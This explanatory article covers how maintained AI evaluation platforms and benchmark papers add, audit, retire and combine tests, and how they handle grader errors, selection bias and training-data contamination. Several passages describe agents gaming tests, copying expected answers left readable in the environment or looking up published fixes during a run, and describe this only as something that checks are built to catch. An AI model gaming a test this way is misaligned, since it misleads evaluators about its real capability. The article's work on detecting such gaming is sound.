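# Maintained AI evaluation platforms and one-time benchmark papers: adding, revising, retiring and combining tests

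## How a maintained evaluation platform differs from a benchmark paper

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most benchmarks begin as a research paper in which a team presents the tasks it wrote, explains how to score the answers, and gives a table of results for the models available at the time. An evaluation platform is an organisation, together with its software, that keeps testing new models and maintains its tests by repairing faulty tasks, dropping tests that have become too easy and adding harder ones. Both produce a table of models and percentages, but a platform's figure for a model can change after publication even though the model has not.

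### One test and its score

In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Explaining what that score means requires most of the field's vocabulary.

Terminal-Bench gives a model work to do at a computer's command line. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, in areas such as system administration, data processing and security. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, break a task into five parts: a written instruction, an environment with the programs and files the work needs, a known-correct solution, test code that runs after the model stops, and limits on time, memory and processors. One attempt by one model at one task is a run. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control program that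 turn it into an agent able to act over many steps. The harness is separate software that gives out the tasks, collects the answers and scores them. Terminal-Bench's harness is Harbor. (Buchanan and colleagues use "agent harness" for the scaffold, so it pays to check which of the two a paper means.)

With 89 tasks, each is worth about 1.1 percentage points, so a score of 89% means roughly 79 tasks passed. A model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so platforms often average repeated runs. For the later Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets three runs per task, or 198 in all. Test code decides whether each run passes. Free-text answers often need a grader model instead, which is an AI model that scores other models' answers. Artificial Analysis uses one for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions.

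On the leaderboard, the published ranking of models by score, Opus 5 scored about the same as the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither had much room to improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that nobody can tell them apart. Contamination is a different problem, in which test questions or answers get into a model's training data and the score then partly reflects memory. This could happen with Terminal-Bench's tasks because they are public. A private test set, which the operator does not publish, offers some protection.

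Artificial Analysis has since added Terminal-Bench 4.0 to its suite, the group of benchmarks it runs together. Its *AI Model Evaluations* now lists version 2.1 as "Legacy", though the 89% was less than five months old. Deciding to stop using a benchmark for current models is called retiring, or deprecating, it.

### What a paper delivers

A benchmark paper fixes a dataset, a scoring rule and a set of results on one date. GPQA is a 2023 collection of science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts score 34%, even with access to the web. GPQA Diamond consists of its 198 hardest questions. Because those questions stay the same, a score from 2023 is on the same scale as one from 2026, and another laboratory can in principle repeat the whole exercise. The test also needs almost no upkeep after publication, so its creators can move on to other work.

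A frozen test keeps some of this value even after the best models have mastered it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected coding benchmark, reports that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of its tasks, so small differences among them are meaningless. Scores for smaller, cheaper and open-weight systems still range from 87.2% to 97.5%, and from 52.9% to 88.2% on the hard subset. If a new product fails a task that every recent system solves, that is also a reason to examine the product.

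Reproducibility is the weakest of these virtues in practice. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 benchmarks and found that 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the paper's own results, and four more had a script for only some of the results. Even good code can break when the software it depends on changes. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes test code that used OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version. Version 1.0 of the library broke such code, and users each patched it in their own way, so their results may no longer be comparable. Leaving a benchmark alone saves its authors work but shifts some of that work to everyone who runs it later.

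### From GLUE to HELM

The larger problem with a frozen test is that it becomes too easy as models improve. On GLUE, a suite of nine language-understanding tasks from 2018, the best average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by May 24, 2019, according to Nangia and Bowman (2019) in *Human vs. Muppet*. Crowdworkers given brief instructions and 20 examples per task averaged 87.1, which was 3.2 points higher. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, then reported that models had passed the level of non-expert humans on GLUE. They introduced SuperGLUE as a replacement, with harder tasks, a software toolkit and a public leaderboard. Less than two years later, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reported that Microsoft's DeBERTa model had scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, above the human baseline of 89.8, and suggested that SuperGLUE might need replacing too.

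SuperGLUE was more than a table of results in a paper because its leaderboard accepted new models, but its questions stayed fixed. The remedy for saturation was a new test with a different scale, so a score of 90.3 on SuperGLUE, for example, can't be converted into a GLUE score.

*Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021) introduced a web platform on which people create new test data against the best current models over several rounds, so that a stronger model leads to a harder next round. Reuel and colleagues note that dynamic benchmarks cope better with saturation and contamination but make results harder to compare.

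HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in November 2022, addressed another weakness of separate papers, that they seldom tested the same models on the same things. Stanford HAI's launch announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022), gives the example of Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic, whose original papers had no datasets in common. HELM's team ran 30 models from 12 providers with the same style of prompt. HELM was built from 42 scenarios, each combining a task, a domain (what kind of text, by whom and from when) and a language. Sixteen were core scenarios, and the other 26 were narrower ones aimed at particular skills and risks.

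HELM has 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. Earlier work had tested these models on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised the figure to 96.0%. The team also published a list of what was missing, such as languages other than English.

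Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) called HELM "a living benchmark" in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* and hoped that its scenarios and metrics would change with the technology. HELM needed updating from the first day. According to the announcement, Meta had released a new model, Galactica, the day before, and the HELM team had not yet evaluated the newest models from AI21 Labs and Cohere, which had become available within the past week. The list of models later grew. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) uses the scores of 37 models from HELM version 0.2.2 and seven new ones from version 0.2.3.

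### What a platform has to keep doing

Maintainers of an evaluation platform both test new models and repair the tests. The repairs are less visible to readers but can matter as much. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI-assisted auditing and attempts to cheat it before release, yet within months its trackers held more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks and found 28 that needed repair. In one, the test code required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, a condition missing from the instruction. In 43% of the 28, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release.

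They then ran 19 agents on both the old and the repaired version. The two rankings were nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order), but Claude Opus 4.6 with the Claude Code scaffold rose three places. More checking before release would not have caught every defect, because some appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the test code rejects it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, an audit of strong agents' failures found 39 faulty tasks that an inspection of the task materials had missed.

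Grader models also need upkeep. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its index to newer graders in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

The third duty is to add and remove tests. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index because it was saturated, and added two tests, one of office work in long projects and one of reasoning over long PDF documents. The next revision added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a test of business software workflows. Artificial Analysis has already followed this with a fifth version of the index, which has different weights and more new tests.

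These changes make older scores hard to compare with newer ones. Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 of the index, and a 63 on version 5.0.1 would mean something else because the tests differ. The platform therefore has to attach a version to every score, give old models scores on the new version, or do both. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* sets out an order of preference for updating old models' scores. If a task has not changed in any way that affects scores, the operator reuses the old result. If only the scoring has changed, the harness regrades the stored answers. The model has to attempt the task again only if the task itself has changed, and this rerun costs the most.

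### Five kinds of platform

Platforms differ in where their scores come from, and that largely settles which duties weigh most on them.

HELM is a harness with leaderboards, including ones for fields such as medicine and finance. Its operators run models through their own open-source software and publish the prompts and answers, so an outsider can inspect a single response or repeat the test. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026.

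The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a composite index, one number computed from scores on several benchmarks. Version 5.0.1 takes a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories that count for 25% each. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, so a model that gains ten points on it gains one point on the index. Another component, AA-Briefcase, rates models by comparing their work, so its scores are not naturally percentages. Its scale needs an anchor, a model or task whose value stays fixed so that ratings keep their meaning. The anchor is GPT-5.5 at medium effort, set at 1,000. A single number is convenient, but it depends on someone's decision about how much coding, for example, should count relative to factual recall.

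LiveBench's operators regularly add new questions to a single benchmark so that models are less likely to have been trained on them.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no fixed questions. Users type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The votes determine the ranking. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* values it as an uncontaminated test of conversation but warns that voters may reward formatting, style or humour, which developers can then optimise for. The operator has few test questions to repair, so the upkeep goes into the voting.

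Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a database of published results from many benchmarks and uses them to compute the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023 and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The index puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI gives 109.7 for Meta's LLaMA-65B of February 2023 (with an interval from 101.7 to 114.1) and 137.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025 (134.9 to 139.4). Item response theory, a method from educational testing, addresses this sort of problem by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Filling such a database costs less than running a suite of tests, but the database includes any errors and differences in procedure from the original testing.

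These kinds overlap in practice. Artificial Analysis, for one, also writes benchmarks of its own.

### The life cycle of a benchmark

After interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, Reuel and colleagues divide a benchmark's life into five stages. In the design stage, developers decide what to measure and which tasks and metric to use. In implementation, they collect the data, write the scoring code and add protections against contamination. In documentation, they explain the tasks, the design decisions and the limitations. During maintenance, they fix bugs, respond to users and check whether the benchmark is still relevant. The last stage is retirement, when models reach the benchmark's ceiling, the task is no longer of interest or something better appears. The developers then tell users, archive the data and code, and mark the benchmark as retired. *When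 AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) advises creators to write down procedures for revision and retirement during the design stage.

The 2024 review scored its 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, each worth 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, and treated an average of 10 as reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.7 for maintenance and 6.1 for implementation. MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose results developers quoted in nearly every model release of the time, scored lowest overall.

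The maintenance score of 9.7, just short of the adequate mark of 10, was based on only three criteria: whether somebody had checked within the last year that the code was usable, whether users had a working channel for feedback, and whether the developers named a contact person. A benchmark with a contact and a feedback channel but no check of the code would reach the mark, scoring (15 + 15 + 0)/3 = 10. No criterion covered whether anyone corrected wrong answers. The reviewers did not score retirement because most of the benchmarks were still in use and nobody could know what their developers would eventually do.

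The review describes practice in 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it on the same benchmarks. Later checks cover only safety benchmarks. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 of them in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and counted 137 with stale code repositories and 96 with stale datasets. Staleness is weak evidence on its own, because finished code may need no changes. Chu and colleagues tried to run the code for 31 safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two researchers independently tried each available repository, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging. Even counting the better of the two attempts, only 39% of the repositories ran without modification, and newer benchmarks did no better than older ones. Papers whose code ran as published were cited at a higher rate, so working code may be rewarded, but the correlation doesn't establish that.

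Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *Between Rigor and Reality* that the field still has no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. They interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, too few to generalise from, but one interview suggests a plausible reason why upkeep lapses. After putting its benchmark online and presenting it at a conference, that developer's team "didn't really know how our benchmark was being used".

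## Choosing and checking new tests

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, 2026, with nine evaluations. Four were unchanged from the previous version, three were revisions of older tests, and two were new. The company also dropped GDPval-AA (office work in 44 occupations), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning across long documents) without direct successors.

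| Evaluation | In v5 | What the model has to do | Top score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | kept | Produce business documents within multi-week projects that have thousands of source files | rating of 1812 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| AutomationBench-AA | kept | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps | 78% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| GDP.pdf | kept | Answer professional questions from long PDFs | 33% (Muse Wonder Full) |
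| FrontierCode 2.0 | new | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainer to accept | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | kept | Complete technical work at a command line | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | new | Carry out scientific research workflows at a command line | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | revised | Solve research-level physics problems | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) |
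| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | revised | Answer factual questions, or abstain when unsure | net score of 48 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| HLE-Diamond | revised | Answer difficult academic questions | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

### What earns a test its place

An operator choosing tests has to weigh whether the tasks resemble work that people want done, how much room the best model has left to improve, whether the grading is reliable, what the suite already covers, and what a run costs.

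FrontierCode is a good example of relevance. Code can pass its tests and still be too sloppy, or go too far beyond the request, for a project's maintainer to accept. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, the 150 tasks in version 1.1 took more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric, which also covers cleanliness and the project's conventions.

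People disagree about which kinds of work a benchmark should test. GDPval-AA drew on occupations across the sectors that contribute to US GDP. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that basing a general benchmark on shares of GDP or a list of occupations is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields with high returns, so their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This selection suits someone tracking the most advanced models, but an insurer choosing a model would learn little from it about how well each one does insurance work.

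The best model on GDPx scores 12%, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but such room can shrink fast. On September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 69% on AutomationBench-AA. By the launch of version 5, seven weeks later, the top score was 78%, so nearly a third of the remaining room had gone.

Grading is harder to judge from outside, and strict scoring rules magnify small grader errors. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, about 13 per task, and its main score counts an answer only if a grader model passes it on every criterion. If the grader wrongly failed 1% of the criteria an answer met, independently of one another, about 12% of perfect answers would count as failures (1 − 0.99^13). AutomationBench-AA uses code instead of a grader model to inspect the simulated apps at the end of the run, and a task scores zero if the model broke something it was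 supposed to leave alone.

The new suite includes a test similar to each of the three that were dropped. AA-Briefcase also tests office work, Terminal-Bench-Science also tests scientific computing, and GDP.pdf also tests long documents, so overlap is a plausible reason for the removals. The suite still has gaps because it is mostly text and entirely in English. Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately.

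The cost of running a test depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each task and the length of each run. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks with three attempts each, so every new model adds 210 runs of up to 1,000 steps. Many models also have several effort settings, each of which needs its own runs. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per index task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum effort. Models get one attempt at each AA-Briefcase task, which saves money but makes the scores depend more on chance.

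### Checking a task before release

Agent tasks have become too large to check by reading. The median task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code. The Terminal-Bench team starts with checks that need few resources. Software analyses the task's files, and a model reviews them against a rubric. The team then runs the task in several ways. An invented example illustrates what problems each run can catch. In this example, the agent must read a year of sales records and write the monthly totals to a file.

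- The reference solution must pass. If the author's solution rounds to whole dollars and the test code compares cents, it fails, and the author learns that the two disagree. A broken environment often shows up here too.
- An agent that does nothing must fail. If the author left a finished file of totals in the environment, the test code would pass an agent that had not typed a single command.
- A frontier agent with normal instructions must run without errors and get the score the team expects. This catches an environment without the software needed to open the records. The reference solution can miss that fault, because its author may have worked out the totals elsewhere and merely written them to the file.
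- An agent told to cheat must not succeed. If the expected totals are in a file that the agent can read, it can copy them without doing any of the work.
- A reviewer model reads the logs and results. Suppose the test code accepts only "January" and the instruction never mentions this. An agent that writes "01" fails with correct totals, and someone has to read the log to find out why.

The last check matters because a frontier agent scores zero whether the task is too hard for it or broken.

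Some faults will still appear only when people use a benchmark, as happened with Terminal-Bench 2.0. The Terminal-Bench team therefore advises releasing a benchmark early and adding a check for each fault that users find. FrontierCode's tasks are private, so the public can't find faults in them this way.

A small trial gives some idea of how much automatic checks miss. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents build coding benchmarks and automatic checks decide which to accept. Three engineers then rated 30 randomly chosen tasks from the accepted benchmarks, one engineer per task, and judged six poor. With so few tasks, the true share could be from about 10% to 37%. Four of the six were unclear or left out necessary details. The engineers also reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and found five wrong. In all five, the grader had given a failing verdict on a task whose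 description omitted something in the original developers' change. The automatic checks can't detect such a fault when it lowers every model's score by the same amount.

### Error rates in published benchmarks

The largest recent audit suggests that faulty tasks are common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read each task's instruction, tests and other files without running the task. It found major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

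The rate of major faults was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, compared with 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety and alignment. Most of the major faults in mathematics were in the instructions, while about half of those in safety were in the grading, which often uses rubrics and grader models.

The auditor makes mistakes too. Human reviewers checked 56 of its major findings and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. If the 73% rate held across all benchmarks, about 19% of all tasks would have a major fault (0.257 × 0.73). This estimate is rough because the 56 findings came from only 12 prominent benchmarks and one task can have several findings. The auditor also misses faults. It found only 14 of the 21 issues for which Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently proposed fixes, even though it had logs of agents' runs. An operator can use such a tool to decide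 which tasks experts should review first, but shouldn't delete tasks based on its findings alone.

### When the low score is the test's fault

A test with a low top score looks attractive to a platform because it seems to leave models plenty of room to improve. CritPt looked like such a test. According to Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions created it, using unpublished problems modelled on entry-level research projects. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3% on CritPt's 70 test questions.

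Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to audit six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, including CritPt and the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the predecessor of HLE-Diamond. The audit covered 308 cases in which a model had apparently failed. In 194 the question or the reference answer was defective, in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in 19 the model was wrong. Defective benchmark items and grading errors therefore accounted for 94% of the apparent failures, which doesn't mean that 94% of all the questions were defective.

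One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same number. A CritPt question asked for the energy of a system of spins without stating which of two common conventions to use, and the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four.

After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on the 54 CritPt questions that the auditors kept of the 56 they reviewed. Most of the increase came before they repaired any wording. The model scored 82.6% on all 56 original questions when the auditors used their own reference answers and grading procedure. The auditors did not have the official answers, so the result depends on their own solutions being right.

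CritPt's creators have since revised the questions, and the new scores are separate evidence for the same conclusion. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, noted that GPT-6 Astra did no better on the original test than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 32%. On the revised test, CritPt v2, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the hardest 40 questions alone. Models now also get a tool for running code, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page still shows results for the original test, with a top score of 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2. A reader who saw only that page would conclude that frontier models fail most research-level physics problems.

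### Cutting CritPt v2 from 70 questions to 40

The corrected CritPt was much easier for the best models. Seven frontier models solved 30 of its 70 questions on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis left those 30 out of the index score and called the other 40 the hard subset. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the subset and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%.

Suppose that both models solve all 30 of the easier questions. Their scores on the full set are then:

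- GPT-6 Astra: (30 + 0.72 × 40) / 70 = 58.8 / 70 = 84%
- Claude Opus 5.5: (30 + 0.61 × 40) / 70 = 54.4 / 70 = 78%

The gap grows from about 6 points on the full set to 11 on the subset because GPT-6 Astra's average lead, 4.4 questions in both cases, is divided by 40 instead of 70. CritPt v2 counts for 10% of the index, so the cut lowers Opus 5.5 by about half a point relative to GPT-6 Astra. The two models are one point apart on the whole index.

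A wider gap is easier to see on a chart, but it is no more certain. If both models always solve the 30 questions, those questions add no random variation, so removing them increases the margin of error by the same factor of 1.75 as the gap.

Dropping the 30 easier questions makes weaker models harder to tell apart. If one model solves 20 of those questions and another solves 10, and both solve 4 of the 40 hard ones, they score 34% and 20% on the full set but 10% each on the subset. Anyone choosing among small or cheap models would do better to look at the score on all 70 questions, which Artificial Analysis still reports separately.

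The choice of tests can similarly affect a whole index. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. Since the tests changed between versions, the wider gap isn't evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

### Selecting tasks by what models get wrong

HLE's creators used a harsher filter, removing any question an AI model answered correctly during testing, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Artificial Analysis says the models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

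This kind of selection is unfair to the models used for filtering. Suppose models A and B each solve 500 of 1,000 candidate questions, including 250 that both solve. If the creators discard every question A solves, A scores 0% on the remaining 500 and B scores 50%, although they did equally well on the full set. For this reason, Artificial Analysis discourages comparing the models used to build HLE with later ones.

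Luck distorts scores in a different way. If A instead has a 50% chance of solving each question, the filter still leaves about 500 questions, but A solves about half of them on the next attempt. Its score rises from 0% to about 50% even though the model hasn't improved.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also concentrates faulty ones, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong reference answer. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are faulty and models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones, the filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. This raises the faulty share from 5% to 21%. Such filtering probably contributed to the errors in HLE. Scale AI, one of HLE's creators, ran a public bounty for finding errors that ended in March 2025, but Ansari and colleagues still judged that 86 of the 202 physics questions they used were flawed.

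The CritPt cut is milder. It removed a question only if all seven models solved it every time, so it can't change the order among those seven. A model outside the group can still benefit. For example, a model that misses three of the 30 removed questions and scores 72% on the rest would tie with GPT-6 Astra on the subset but trail it by about four points on the full set.

An audit can reintroduce the bias if it checks only the questions a model failed. Ansari and colleagues checked only the HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on every attempt, and they excluded the 86 flawed ones. The model's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the remaining 116. If it had scored zero on the excluded 86, removing them would by itself have raised the score to 82% (47.3 × 202 / 116), so exclusion can account for the entire rise. Flawed questions should be excluded, and the auditors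 point out that models often solved them correctly despite a wrong reference answer. But any flawed questions that the model passed stayed in. Checking a random sample of the passed questions would give an estimate of how many there are.

Operators can limit the bias in several ways. The simplest is to choose questions by something other than model results. GPQA Diamond consists of questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. If operators use models to filter questions, they should use models from several developers, name them, and run them again after the selection is final. It also helps to test models that had no part in the selection, as *Benchmark Factory* does. Experts should review the questions that every model fails before anyone treats those failures as room for improvement.

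## Keeping test questions out of training data

Even a question with no flaws is of little use to an operator if the model has already seen the answer. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real issues in open-source Python projects. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

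### How models come to know the answers

Developers train models on large parts of the internet, where people usually copy published questions into code repositories, forum posts and papers, often with the answers. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Models did far worse on problems published after their training data ended. On older problems, their performance was highly correlated with how often the problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code.

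A developer can also train on test questions deliberately. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The researchers trained one copy on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the first. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 40.0%, compared with 21.7%. But a third copy, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2%, so a high score alone doesn't reveal whether a model was trained on the test questions.

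Training on tasks that resemble the test is harder to judge than training on the test itself. *SWE-rebench* (2025) offers more than 21,000 Python tasks for both training and testing coding agents. A developer who trains on them breaks no rule, but the model may improve more at this type of task than at programming in general. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because it can happen without any test question leaking.

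An agent with web access can also look up the answer during the test. This isn't strictly contamination, and using recent questions doesn't reduce the risk. Coding tasks taken from GitHub are especially vulnerable because the real fix is usually public before the task is created. SWE-rebench's maintainers therefore switch off web search in Claude Code and Codex, and Artificial Analysis gives a score of zero to any FrontierCode attempt that its scanner flags for looking up the solution.

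### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Most developers of frontier models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. A common method is to compare the model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The model could have memorised the earlier questions but not the later ones, so if it does worse on the later ones, memorisation is a possible explanation.

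In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) examined how far this inference can be trusted. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from some of these papers into questions that take more than five steps of reasoning. After filtering and human checks, 1,643 questions remained, spread roughly evenly over the period. They then tested eight models from four developers, with training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

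The models scored slightly higher on questions from after their cutoffs, by 2.2 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8), which taken at face value suggests no contamination. The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the papers' abstracts, keeping the original wording. For an earlier benchmark called RealMath, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs. On 400 of the team's own papers, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower. These smaller drops are weak evidence on their own, because five blanks per paper give 2,000 answers, and if half fall on each side of the cutoff, the difference has a standard error of about two points.

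GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored clearly lower on problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, that were published after their training cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini reword 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked, and the models no longer showed a clear drop. The original wording had probably helped them recall problems they had seen in training.

A further experiment used OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. The researchers picked 40 papers from that data and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for reasoning questions that o4-mini had written from the same papers. The absence of a drop in scores therefore doesn't show that a model's training data excluded the sources of the questions.

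A model may score lower on questions published after its training cutoff because they are harder, not because it memorised the earlier ones. An operator can check this with a control model whose training ended before either set of questions appeared. Suppose that model A scores 60% on questions from before its cutoff and 48% on later ones, while model B, an older control, scores 40% and 31%. B can't have memorised either set, so its nine-point drop suggests that the later questions are harder. Memorisation would then explain only about three points of A's 12-point drop. This is a rough estimate, since harder questions need not lower both models' scores by the same number of points.

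Other methods measure a model's confidence instead of its accuracy. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces CoDeC, which compares a model's confidence with and without other examples from the same dataset in the prompt. In tests of six models on benchmarks with yearly editions, the median contamination score was 5 to 15 points lower for editions published after the training cutoff. The method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which developers of proprietary models often withhold.

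### Running a private test set

Platforms increasingly prevent leaks by not publishing the questions. Artificial Analysis reports that 60% of the weight in version 5 of its index comes from evaluations with private test sets or withheld answers. AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0 and AA-Omniscience contribute 15% each, CritPt v2 contributes 10% and AutomationBench-AA contributes 5%.

Different organisations hold these tests. Artificial Analysis wrote AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience. Cognition, which wrote FrontierCode, and the software company Zapier, which wrote AutomationBench, let Artificial Analysis run tasks that the public can't see. CritPt has an official grading server that scores the models' answers, so a platform can run the test without holding the answer key.

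An operator can limit who sees a private test as follows:

1. It stores the questions apart from the answers and sends the model only the question.
2. If the model has open weights, the operator runs it on its own computers or through an independent host, and the developer receives nothing.
3. If the model is proprietary, the question has to go to the developer or to a cloud company that hosts the model. The operator can ask for terms that forbid storing the prompts or training on them, but it can't inspect the logs.
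4. For agent tasks, the operator keeps the test code out of the agent's environment. Terminal-Bench 4.0, though public, works this way, with the grading in a separate container.
5. The operator publishes the scores without the questions.

The third step is the weak one, because the developer of a proprietary model may receive every question the first time anyone tests that model. Scoring can expose the answers too. Artificial Analysis grades AA-Omniscience with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which needs the correct answer to judge the tested model's answer. The company hosting the grader therefore receives the whole answer key, whichever model is being tested. None of this shows that anyone trains on the material, but the test's secrecy depends on the conduct of companies with an interest in the results. AutomationBench-AA scores with code, so it doesn't need to send answers to a grading model.

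### Matching a public sample to the private set

Readers can't see what the questions in a fully private test are like. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it published 600 of the 6,000 questions, partly to help developers build more reliable models. The mix of topics and the level of model performance were similar to those of the full set. Because developers could then train on the 600 published questions, these were no longer suitable for scoring models.

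For version 1.1, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 published questions and the saturated ones, corrected ambiguous or faulty questions, and added new ones. The revised set has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis then released a new public sample, calibrated so that accuracy, hallucination rate and overall performance were consistent with those on the private set.

To check that the public and private sets match, an operator runs many models on both and compares their scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a correlation of 0.991 between public and private net scores for 86 models at launch, with public scores 0.2 points lower on average. Because the company had calibrated the sample to produce this agreement, the figures aren't independent evidence that the training data was clean, but they are more useful as a baseline for later models.

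With a correlation of 0.991, scores typically deviate from the trend by about 13% of their standard deviation (√(1 − 0.991²) ≈ 0.13). If the standard deviation were 25 points, the typical deviation would be about 3 points. If a later model scored 40 on the private set, a public score of 43 would be unremarkable, but 55 would suggest that the model had trained on the public questions. A leak of the private questions would instead raise the private score relative to the public one. If both sets leaked, the gap could disappear, and comparing the scores would not detect the leaks.

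A public sample has to be large enough to show whether a model has been trained on it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) released 24 of its 100 software engineering tasks and held back the other 76. It published the environments, graders and results for the 24 tasks, so outsiders can inspect how the scoring works. But each of these tasks is worth about four points of the public average, so a few unusual results could hide or imitate the effect of training on them.

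### What outsiders can't check

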